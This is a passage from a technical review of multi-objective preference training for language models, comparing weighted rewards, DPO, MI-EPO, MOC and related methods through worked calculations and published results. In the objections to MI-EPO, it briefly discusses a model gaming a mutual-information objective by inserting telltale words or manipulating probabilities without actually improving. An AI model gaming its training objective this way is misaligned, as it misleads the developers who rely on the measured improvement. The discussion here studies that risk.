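Lowering β removes most of this variance, and in practice β is often low. Wang and colleagues used a setting equivalent to a β of about 0.01 in their experiments with two rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. At that value, if two answers are otherwise equally likely, the one whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. No training run will match such odds exactly, but a low β clearly favors the answer with the higher reward.

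The exception is a request for equal weights, which gives both answers a weighted reward of 0.5, so the ideal model keeps the reference model's proportions however small β is. Across the usual 11 preference vectors, this request would account for half of the β = 0.1 model's average variance in helpfulness.

These figures don't apply to DPO losses, which ignore the size of the reward gap. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used a separate, weighted DPO loss for each objective. For the list and the refusal, the total loss is

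−w₁ log σ(h) − w₂ log σ(−h)

where h is β times the change in the log-odds of the list relative to the reference model. The loss is lowest when σ(h) equals w₁. If the two answers start out equally likely, this makes the final odds (w₁/w₂)^(1/β). At (0.8, 0.2) and β = 0.1, they are about a million to one. At equal weights they are again one to one, so this method also allows the model to alternate between listing animals and refusing.

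### Same average, different answers

Someone who asks for equal weights presumably wants a compromise in each answer. A weighted reward doesn't express that wish. Kim and colleagues write the objective as the weighted sum of the average rewards, minus the penalty:

w₁ · E[r₁] + w₂ · E[r₂] − f(π)

The weighted reward depends only on the average score for each objective. A model that gives the list half the time and refuses the other half has average scores of (0.5, 0.5). A model that always gives a vague reply scoring 0.5 on both objectives has the same averages and therefore the same weighted reward, although the first model's scores have a variance of 0.25 on each objective and the second model's have none.

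The penalty can even make the more varied model the better one. Suppose the reference model gives the list, the refusal and the vague reply each a third of the time. All three have a weighted reward of 0.5 at equal weights, so the ideal model keeps those proportions. Always giving the vague reply would earn the same reward but add a penalty of β ln 3, or 0.11 at β = 0.1. Giving the list half the time and the refusal half the time would add a penalty of only 0.04.

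A good compromise changes this, because its weighted reward is higher than either extreme's. The table shows the ideal share of compromises at equal weights for different scores on both objectives. As before, each answer starts with a one-third share.

| Compromise's score on both objectives | Share of compromises, β = 1 | Share of compromises, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
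| 0.60 | 36% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 86% |

The variance under a balanced request depends on the shape of the Pareto front. If a compromise response scores well above the straight line between the extremes, training makes it common. But if it falls below that line, a smaller β makes it rarer, and users who ask for balance mostly get one extreme or the other. This is a known limit of weighted sums, and interpreting the prompt more accurately wouldn't remove it.

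GX-Chen and colleagues study the same formula, but they want models to produce many different good answers. They show that common settings lead to very few. Their remedy changes the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely. This makes sense for finding several solutions to a chemistry problem, but applied to the weighted reward at equal weights, it could make the list and the refusal equally likely. Variety in wording doesn't have this drawback, since two refusals can be worded very differently and have the same scores.

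### One answer or many

Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on how the user benefits from the answers. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues discuss two ways to measure this in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Let u be a utility function, which turns scores on all objectives into one number for how satisfied the user is. A developer can maximise the utility of the average scores,

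u( E[r] )

or the average utility of single outcomes,

E[ u(r) ]

For a weighted sum, the two are always equal, so the calculations above didn't need to specify whether averaging or weighting came first. For other utility functions, the two can lead to very different models.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, the commuter can be late on some days as long as they are usually on time, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. A patient who can choose a treatment only once is in a similar position to the commuter who faces fines.

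Suppose a user needs an answer to be both helpful and harmless, so the utility u is the product of the two scores. The half-and-half mixture of lists and refusals has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), and the utility of those averages is 0.25. But every answer in the mixture scores zero on one objective, so the mixture's average utility is 0. A model that always scores (0.4, 0.4) has a utility of 0.16 by either measure. Only this model ever gives the user a useful answer, although it looks worse on a plot of average scores.

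This also happens outside language models. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) describe a policy whose average return is 50 per cent higher than another's on both objectives but whose utility is zero in every episode. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) lists risk, fairness and saturation (when more of something stops helping) among the reasons to apply the utility function to each outcome before averaging.

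An operator who answers thousands of questions a day might care mostly about the average quality of the answers, while the operator of a children's homework site has more reason to worry about a single bad one.

Hayes and colleagues point out that many reinforcement-learning methods can't maximise average utility, because a non-linear function of the total reward can't be split into one part for rewards already received and another for rewards still to come. This is less of a problem for language models. Lee and colleagues, for example, give rewards only when the answer is complete, so a developer could apply the utility function u to the finished answer's scores and train on the result like any other reward.

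The choice of u still matters. The sum of the squared scores rises with each score, but maximising it would encourage extremes, because the list and the refusal each get a utility of 1 and the vague reply only 0.5. Cheng and colleagues trained the utility functions in UC-MOA partly to capture variance and skewness. They draw on earlier research showing that maximising the average of any strictly increasing utility function gives a Pareto-optimal distribution of rewards, but such a distribution can still have high variance. UC-MOA also uses its functions to label answers for supervised fine-tuning, which isn't the same as maximising average utility, so that result doesn't show that its answers vary less.

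### Why target rewards are different

A model that follows target rewards perfectly gives only answers that meet the target. If a user requests scores of 0.5 and 0.5, the model can't alternate between the list and the refusal. Since Rewards-in-Context rounds its targets to one decimal place, each score would stay within about 0.05 of its target, and its variance would be below 0.001. The same limit holds across questions, as long as every question has an answer with the requested scores.

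For this method, weak following has a direct effect on variance. Suppose the training scores have a variance of 1, and the fine-tuned model reproduces that overall spread when it receives the targets that occur in the data. By the law of total variance, applied to targets instead of questions,

1 = variance between the average scores for different targets + average variance under one target

If targets and obtained scores are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.9, the target explains 81 per cent of the variance and 19 per cent remains. With a correlation of 0.5, 75 per cent remains. A model that ignores the target imitates the whole dataset, good answers and bad, so its scores have the full variance of 1.

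Weak following can instead lower the variance of a model trained on weighted rewards, because a model that ignores the weights it is given learns to give everyone the equal-weights answer. So Xie and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for Rewards-in-Context than for MO-ODPO. The high dispersion of Rewards-in-Context in the published figures also fits this.

Impossible targets could produce the same pattern, though. With two objectives, the formula in Rewards-in-Context turns any weight of at least 0.5 into a request for the maximum score, and each of the 11 test vectors contains such a weight. Xie and colleagues followed the official code for their baselines, so every request in their two-objective tests probably included a target score that almost no answer in the data reaches. The high dispersion may show how the model responds to requests it can't meet. A fairer test would use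 targets near the middle of the range to measure how well the model follows targets that are possible.

### How to tell the causes apart

A developer could distinguish most of these causes by sampling repeated answers. They could take 200 questions, combine each with all 11 preference vectors, and sample 20 answers for every combination. That makes 44,000 answers, twice as many as one answer to each of 2,000 questions under every vector. The variance among the 20 answers, averaged over questions, measures consistency. The variance between the questions' averages, minus a twentieth of the variance among answers, measures the effect of the questions. The subtraction corrects for the sampling noise that remains in an average of 20 answers.

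Using the same questions for every request also makes small effects easier to detect. Wang recommends comparing models on one question at a time, so that differences in question difficulty don't hide differences between the models. On HumanEval, combining this with averaging over repeated answers reduced the standard error from about 6 points to between 1 and 2. A developer can compare two requests to one model the same way, by subtracting the average helpfulness at (0.5, 0.5) from the average at (0.6, 0.4) for each question. Questions where the difference is near zero are worth checking, because the model may be ignoring the weights or one answer may be best for both requests.

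The weighted reward of each answer helps to identify strays. If a list and a refusal have about the same weighted reward at equal weights, the objective allows a mixture of the two. If a refusal has a much lower weighted reward than the list at (0.8, 0.2), it is a worse answer to the request, and either the model misread the request or the penalty is strong. Comparing the variance of the weighted reward with the variance of the separate scores would therefore help to distinguish strays from allowed mixtures.

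Plotting the variance for each preference vector would also help, since CRD averages over them. If the objective is the cause, the variance should be highest near equal weights, as in the example with β at 0.1. Misreading should often make it lowest there instead. Suppose the average scores for the 11 requests run evenly from −1 to +1, and 20 per cent of answers suit a request picked at random. If the variance within each kind of answer is again 0.25, the total is 0.33 at the centre and 0.49 at the extremes, because the misread answers land further, on average, from an extreme request. This test would need no new answers if the researchers have kept the individual scores.

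| Cause | Where the variance appears | Weighted rewards of answers to one question | Requests with the most variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Between questions | Similar | Depends on the questions |
| Occasional misreading | Within questions, or between them if the same questions always fail | Lower for strays | Often the extremes |
| A mixture the objective allows | Within questions | Nearly equal | Near equal weights |
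| A strong penalty | Within questions | Lower for some answers that the reference model gives often | Little difference between requests |

Generation settings can also add variance. Xie and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so some long answers probably stopped in mid-sentence. Where an answer stops could affect its helpfulness score. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much this matters. Always choosing the most likely next word would bring the variance among repeated answers to zero, but a user who asked for balance might then get a refusal every time.

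Misreading and a strong penalty are the hardest causes to separate, since both produce answers with low weighted rewards. The model's own probabilities can help here. If someone changes the weights from w to w′ and keeps the question and two answers the same, the reference model's part of the formula cancels. The log-odds of answer y₁ over answer y₂ should then change by

(w′ − w) · ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

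where the dot means multiplying the entries for each objective and adding the results. For the list and the refusal with β at 0.1, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) should raise the log-odds by 6. A model that ignores its weights would show no change, and one that underreacts might show a change of 2 or 3. With β at 1, the expected change is only 0.6, so a small response would be no sign of misreading.

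This check needs no sampling, because the developer only computes the probabilities of two existing answers under two prompts. It assumes reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and real models won't match the formula exactly because training stops before they reach the optimum. The expected change is different for a model trained with DPO, but a change near zero on many conflicting pairs would still be strong evidence that the model isn't using the weights in its prompt.

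## Training methods that tie answers to the request

MO-ODPO never compares the same answer under two requests, so the model learns what the weights mean only indirectly. Two methods from 2026 add a term that ties answers to the request more directly. MI-EPO, by Xie and colleagues, trains a model so that the preference vector in the prompt can be inferred from its answers. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), by He and colleagues, penalises a model when its average scores differ too much from the numbers in the vector.

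### How much an answer reveals about the request

Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With X for the question, W for the preference vector and Y for the answer, it is

I(Y; W | X) = H(W | X) − H(W | Y, X)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the weights before anyone reads the answer, and the second is what remains afterwards.

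Suppose users make only two requests about hunting, equally often, and the model either lists animals or refuses. Before reading the answer, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which request the user made.

| Share of lists at (0.8, 0.2) | Share of lists at (0.2, 0.8) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
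| 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

The model in the last row does the opposite of what users ask, yet its answers reveal as much about the weights as those in the third row. The objective therefore needs the reward scores as well as mutual information with the weights.

Xie and colleagues bring these in by imagining that each request picks one objective at random, with the weights as probabilities. At (0.8, 0.2), it picks helpfulness 80 per cent of the time. If Z is the objective picked and C_Z records whether an answer is the preferred one on that objective, the full aim is to maximise I(Y; C_Z, W, Z | X). The chain rule splits this into

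I(Y; W | X) + I(Y; Z | X, W) + I(Y; C_Z | X, W, Z)

The middle term is zero. The model sees the weights but not the random pick, so the pick says nothing more about the answer. Averaging the last term over the picks leaves

I(Y; W | X) + Σₖ wₖ · I(Y; Cₖ | X, W)

The first part makes answers carry information about the weights, and the second makes them score well on the objectives in proportion to those weights. For the second part, Xie and colleagues use the DPO loss, citing *InfoPO*, by Xiao, Ge and colleagues, for the link between DPO and mutual information. Each objective has its own DPO loss, multiplied by its weight, and the training program adds up these weighted losses instead of picking an objective at random.

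### The added loss

Nobody can compute the first part exactly, since that would mean summing over every possible answer. A standard method called InfoNCE replaces it with a guessing game. Take one answer and two preference vectors, w⁺, which was in the prompt when the model wrote the answer, and w⁻, drawn at random. A scoring function has to pick out w⁺. If L is the average of minus the log of the probability it gives to the right choice, the mutual information is at least ln 2 − L. (This is in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69.)

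Xie and colleagues score each vector in the same way that DPO scores an answer, by how much likelier the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. The loss is then

−log σ( β_w log [π(y|x, w⁺) / π_ref(y|x, w⁺)] − β_w log [π(y|x, w⁻) / π_ref(y|x, w⁻)] )

It has the same form as the DPO loss, but with one answer and two vectors in place of two answers and one vector.

Suppose the model wrote the hunting list at (0.8, 0.2), and the program drew (0.3, 0.7) as the other vector. Suppose also that the list is 20 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model at the first vector, and about a seventh as likely at the second. The logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and −2, so they differ by about 5. Xie and colleagues multiply this difference by β_w, which they set to 0.01, so the loss is −log σ(0.05), or 0.668. If the two ratios were equal, the loss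 would be 0.693.

Because β_w is so small, each update is weak but hardly fades as training succeeds. An update falls to half its initial strength only when the difference between the logarithms reaches about 110, compared with about 11 in the DPO losses, where β is 0.1.

The added loss reuses both answers that the model wrote for the DPO losses and needs no new reward scores. The only extra work is to compute the answers' probabilities again with w⁻ in the prompt.

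### The stopped gradient

During the update, the program treats the part of the loss that contains w⁺ as a fixed number, which is called stopping the gradient. The update can then make the list less likely at (0.3, 0.7) but can't directly make it more likely at (0.8, 0.2).

Xie and colleagues say this prevents the model from overfitting to its own answers. The added loss does not depend on reward scores, so without the stop, each update would also reinforce the answer the model had just written, even if it was bad.

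A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what the remaining half does. With β_w near zero, the average update changes an answer's log-odds at a given request in proportion to

(its share at this request) − (its average share over all requests)

The added loss can't make a model follow the requested weights if it ignores them completely. If the model lists animals half the time whatever the weights, lists are equally common for every request, and the updates cancel out on average. The DPO losses first have to create some difference between requests, which the added loss then enlarges. For example, if lists make up 40 per cent of answers at (0.3, 0.7) and 60 per cent on average, the added loss makes them rarer at (0.3, 0.7).

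The same formula suggests how MI-EPO could reduce reward variance. With equal weights, training on a weighted sum can leave the model alternating between lists and refusals. Suppose that, for one request, the model gives a list, a refusal and a list with a licence reminder a third of the time each, while their average shares over all requests are 45, 45 and 10 per cent. The added loss then makes the first two answers less likely and the third more likely, because the first two are more common on average than for this request and the third is less common. It would also raise the probability of a useless answer that was rare for other requests.

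### Results against MO-ODPO

Setting β_w to zero makes the added loss a constant, and Xie and colleagues state that MI-EPO is then equivalent to MO-ODPO. Comparing the two methods therefore tests only the added loss, at least for their version of MO-ODPO, which uses separate DPO losses.

| Task and model | Measure | MO-ODPO | MI-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Alpaca-7B | Hypervolume | 1.54 | **2.70** |
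| | Mean inner product | 0.82 | **1.01** |
| | CRD | 0.62 | **0.29** |
| Assistant with two objectives, Qwen3-8B | Hypervolume | 1.68 | **1.98** |
| | Mean inner product | 0.64 | **0.68** |
| | CRD | 0.57 | **0.52** |
| Assistant with three objectives, Qwen3-8B | Hypervolume | 3.12 | **5.84** |
| | Mean inner product | 0.27 | **0.35** |
| | CRD | 0.47 | **0.44** |

MI-EPO did better on every measure. Its hypervolume gain on the safety task is 68.8 per cent in the paper's text, but 75 per cent when calculated from the paper's table. A baseline of 1.60 instead of 1.54 would give 68.8 per cent, so one of the numbers may come from an earlier run.

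MI-EPO reduced reward dispersion by a large amount only on the safety task. The variance, measured by the square root of CRD (the cube root for three objectives), fell by about 32 per cent on the safety task, 4 per cent on the assistant task with two objectives and 2 per cent with three. These figures are rough because of CRD's weaknesses. With three objectives, Rewarded Soups still had the lowest CRD.

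The three-objective result does not clearly support the idea that answers vary because the model follows the request weakly. Hypervolume rose by 87 per cent and the mean inner product by 30 per cent, but the answers stayed almost as dispersed as before. Either most of the variance on this task has another cause, or the gains came mainly from better answers overall. The safety task fits the explanation much better, since all three measures improved together.

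It is unclear why the safety task benefited so much more. It used a different model and different questions, and its learning rate was two and a half times as high. The sampling may also have mattered. For safety, Xie and colleagues used a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5, which often produces extreme vectors. The helpfulness weights in w⁺ and w⁻ then differ by more than 0.8 in about 13 per cent of draws, compared with 4 per cent under the uniform sampling used for the assistant tasks. Distant vectors usually require different answers, so the model can learn more from them through the added loss. Testing several values of β_w and the concentration on one task would help explain the difference, but the paper reports only one setting for each task.

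### Three objections to MI-EPO

**Similar requests should often get the same answer.** The added loss treats (0.60, 0.40) and (0.55, 0.45) as no more alike than (1, 0) and (0, 1). When the two vectors are sampled uniformly, their helpfulness weights differ by less than 0.1 in 19 per cent of draws. The list with a licence reminder is the best answer at both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), but if the model writes it at one, an update can make it less likely at the other.

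This is less damaging than it looks, because when the answer is equally common under both requests, updates on other answers tend to cancel the effect. But accidental differences between neighbouring requests can grow along with useful ones. A simple remedy would be to multiply the added loss by the distance between the two vectors.

**An answer can reveal the requested weights without being any better.** A model could open every answer with "Sure!" when helpfulness has most of the weight and with "Well," when harmlessness does. A reader could guess those weights from the first word, even if the rest of the answer never changed.

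Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, warn that if the model in training also supplies the probabilities used to measure mutual information, it may learn to manipulate those probabilities without usefully changing its behaviour. Their method, MIPO, measures the information with a fixed base model, whereas MI-EPO's loss uses the model in training.

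An earlier method, SAMI, had a similar problem. It trains a model to make its answers informative about a set of written principles. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) found that pushing this objective too far could produce "gibberish", and they limited the number of early updates to keep the model close to its starting point. Although SAMI used no reward scores, after three rounds GPT-4 rated its answers above the base model's on 66 per cent of helpfulness questions and 77 per cent of harmlessness questions, so more informative answers can also be better.

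MI-EPO has some protection, because its DPO losses reward good answers and discourage large departures from the reference model. The mean inner product also rose on all three tasks, so the added loss did more than insert telltale words, though it could still have inserted some. One could check by testing whether a classifier can identify which request produced each answer in pairs with nearly equal scores.

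**Lower variance may mean less variety.** Xie and colleagues answer this one with another identity:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; W | X) + H(Y | W, X)

The total variety of answers to a question equals the information the answers carry about the weights in the request, plus the variety that remains under each request. One argument is that raising this information encourages more diverse answers overall while keeping them consistent with the request.

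That follows only if the second term doesn't shrink by as much. For example, a model might list animals or refuse with equal probability under each of two requests. It then has 1 bit of total variety, all of it within requests. If training makes it always list under one request and always refuse under the other, the total is still 1 bit, but a user who asks twice with the same weights now gets the same answer both times.

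Whether that is a loss depends on whether the texts or only their scores vary less. A user who wants ten jokes at "humour 0.9" needs ten different texts, though they could all be equally funny. CRD measures only the scores, so the wording can still vary widely when CRD is low. The paper doesn't measure how much the texts vary, so its reply remains theoretical.

### Multi-Objective Control

He and colleagues train their model with PPO to maximise

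c₁ · (weighted reward) − c₂ · max( 0, MSE(E[r], w) − φ )

where E[r] is the list of average scores and MSE is the mean squared difference between those averages and the preference vector w. The tolerance φ is 0.1, and the penalty applies only when the error exceeds it.

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ add up to 1, and the program recomputes them during training to get the shortest possible mixture of the two terms' gradients. If that mixture isn't zero, a small step along it improves both terms. Suppose the gradients are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 1. The shortest mixture gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the longer gradient doesn't dominate, and both terms improve at the same rate. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest mixture is zero, so no small step can improve both terms.

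Doing this exactly would require a separate pass through the whole network for each gradient. He and colleagues instead minimise an upper bound that they compute from the PPO advantages. This needs about the same computing resources as an ordinary run with one objective. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

The fishing-and-wood game shows what the penalty changes. In each of an episode's 200 steps, the agent tries either to catch a fish or to gather wood, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It collects about 100 items on average however it divides its time, so the Pareto front is a straight line. At a wood weight of 0.8, gathering only wood gives a weighted reward of 80, while 80 pieces of wood and 20 fish give 68. Gathering only wood, as ordinary training does, is therefore correct if the numbers are weights. If the user meant them as proportions, the correct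 result is an 80–20 split, and MOC came close to it.

The scale of the rewards complicates this reading for language models. He and colleagues subtract the running average from each score, divide by twice the standard deviation and add 1, so an average answer scores 1 on every objective. A request for 0.8 therefore means a score 0.4 standard deviations below average, and a request for 0.2 means a score 1.6 standard deviations below.

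The penalty can then lower an objective to which the user gave a positive weight. Suppose the request gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness a weight of 0.2, and their average scores are 0.9 and 0.7. The error is 0.13, above the tolerance. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the two terms together raise helpfulness with a strength of 0.35 and lower harmlessness with a strength of 0.15. This spreads the points along the front, but a user who gave harmlessness a weight of 0.2 probably didn't want training to make the model more harmful.

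### How well MOC follows requests

He and colleagues tested each of the objective's two parts without the other, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The last column shows how many of the 55 pairs of requests produced points in the wrong order, calculated from the published Kendall's tau values.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
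| Weighted reward and penalty | **10.9** | **0.96** | **1** |
| Weighted reward only | 6.3 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 | 27 |

This is good evidence that the penalty helps the model follow the request, because the prompt format stayed the same. The penalty alone gave almost random order, which is more surprising because it directly rewards reaching the requested scores. The wide tolerance may be part of the reason. A model that always averaged 0.5 on both objectives would receive no penalty at any weight from 0.2 to 0.8, which covers seven of the 11 requests.

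In the test on unseen preference vectors, MOC's tau was 1.0 throughout, while Rewards-in-Context's ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. Judging by these values, each set probably had only about five vectors, so one misordered pair changes tau a lot. With three objectives, MOC's average tau was 0.66 versus 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context, and its hypervolume was 50.3 versus 27.6. The three-objective tau compares each objective's weight with its own score, so it isn't directly comparable with the two-objective figures, but control was still far from perfect.

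Individual answers can be odd even when the average scores are as expected. When asked how to get close to a crocodile, MOC's model generated advice to approach slowly or throw food when all the weight was on helpfulness, and to wear a really big hat when it was all on humour. With equal weights, it generated advice to use enchantments and leather armour, which is not obviously a mixture of the other two answers.

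### Averages and single answers

MOC's penalty averages the scores before squaring, so it doesn't depend on how the scores vary around their average. For example, one agent in the fishing game might spend 80 per cent of every episode gathering wood, while another gathers only wood in 80 per cent of episodes and only fishes in the rest. Both average 80 pieces of wood and 20 fish, so they have the same weighted reward and the same penalty. But the standard deviation of the wood collected per episode is about 6 for the first agent and 40 for the second.

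For a single objective, the average squared distance between an answer's score r and the requested score w is

E[(r − w)²] = (E[r] − w)² + Var(r)

MOC's stated penalty contains only the first term on the right. Penalizing the left-hand side would also discourage variance, and the implementation may be closer to this than the formula is. The pseudocode uses the scores of individual answers to set the coefficients, and an appendix defines the distance for a single score vector. He and colleagues show the standard deviations only as the sizes of points in a plot, so readers can't tell how much MOC affects them.

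### Other methods with related aims

MIPO, from Nam and colleagues, reverses MI-EPO's comparison by keeping the request fixed and comparing two answers. Suppose a user with a doctorate in mathematics asks for an explanation of random variables. The base model writes the preferred answer with the user's background in the prompt. It writes the rejected answer with another user's background, such as a seventh grader's, or with none. Ordinary DPO training on these pairs improved personalisation by 3 to 16 per cent over prompting in most of the models tested, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. *MCLR* (2026) uses a similar comparison for models that generate samples of a requested class, and it treats samples from the wrong class as the rejected ones.

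MIPO could also work with preference vectors, although Nam and colleagues tested it with descriptions of users, not numbers. The model would generate the rejected answer from a different vector. But the base model must already respond to the numbers at least a little, or the preferred and rejected answers won't differ systematically.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which changes how conflicting objectives are combined. When an answer is worse than expected on one objective but better on the others, PLC shrinks that objective's negative advantage before adding it to the others. This is meant to allow a temporary loss on one objective that may lead to a better trade-off later.

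This could increase variance at equal weights. Suppose a list has advantages of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. An ordinary weighted sum gives 0. With PLC's temperature at 1, the negative advantage shrinks to −0.54 and the total becomes +0.23. A refusal with the opposite advantages also gets +0.23, while a compromise with advantages of 0 gets 0. Training would favour both extremes over the compromise.

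In the published results at equal weights, PLC had the highest average reward of the multi-objective methods on both model sizes, but the evidence on variability was mixed. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it had the largest standard deviations on both rewards, at 1.90 and 1.54. On the smaller model, its standard deviations were lower than those of two of the three competing methods. These figures pool different questions, so they don't show how consistent the answers to any one question were.

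The table compares what each method changes. It includes MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, which selects the preference vectors for training.

| Method | What it changes | Likely effect on variance under one request |
|---|---|---|
| MI-EPO | Makes an answer less likely under other preference vectors | Lower, if answers typical of other requests cause the variance |
| MOC | Moves average scores towards the requested numbers | None from the penalty as written |
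| MAESTRO | Trains more on requests with low rewards | Only indirect |
| MIPO | Prefers answers written for the right user | Unknown for numerical preferences |
| PLC | Reduces the penalty for a loss on one objective | Possibly higher near equal weights |

MI-EPO separates the answers to different requests and MOC sets where their average scores should lie, so the two methods could work together. Nobody has yet compared them directly. Xie and colleagues tested MI-EPO against MO-ODPO, Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups, while He and colleagues tested MOC against the last two but not MO-ODPO.
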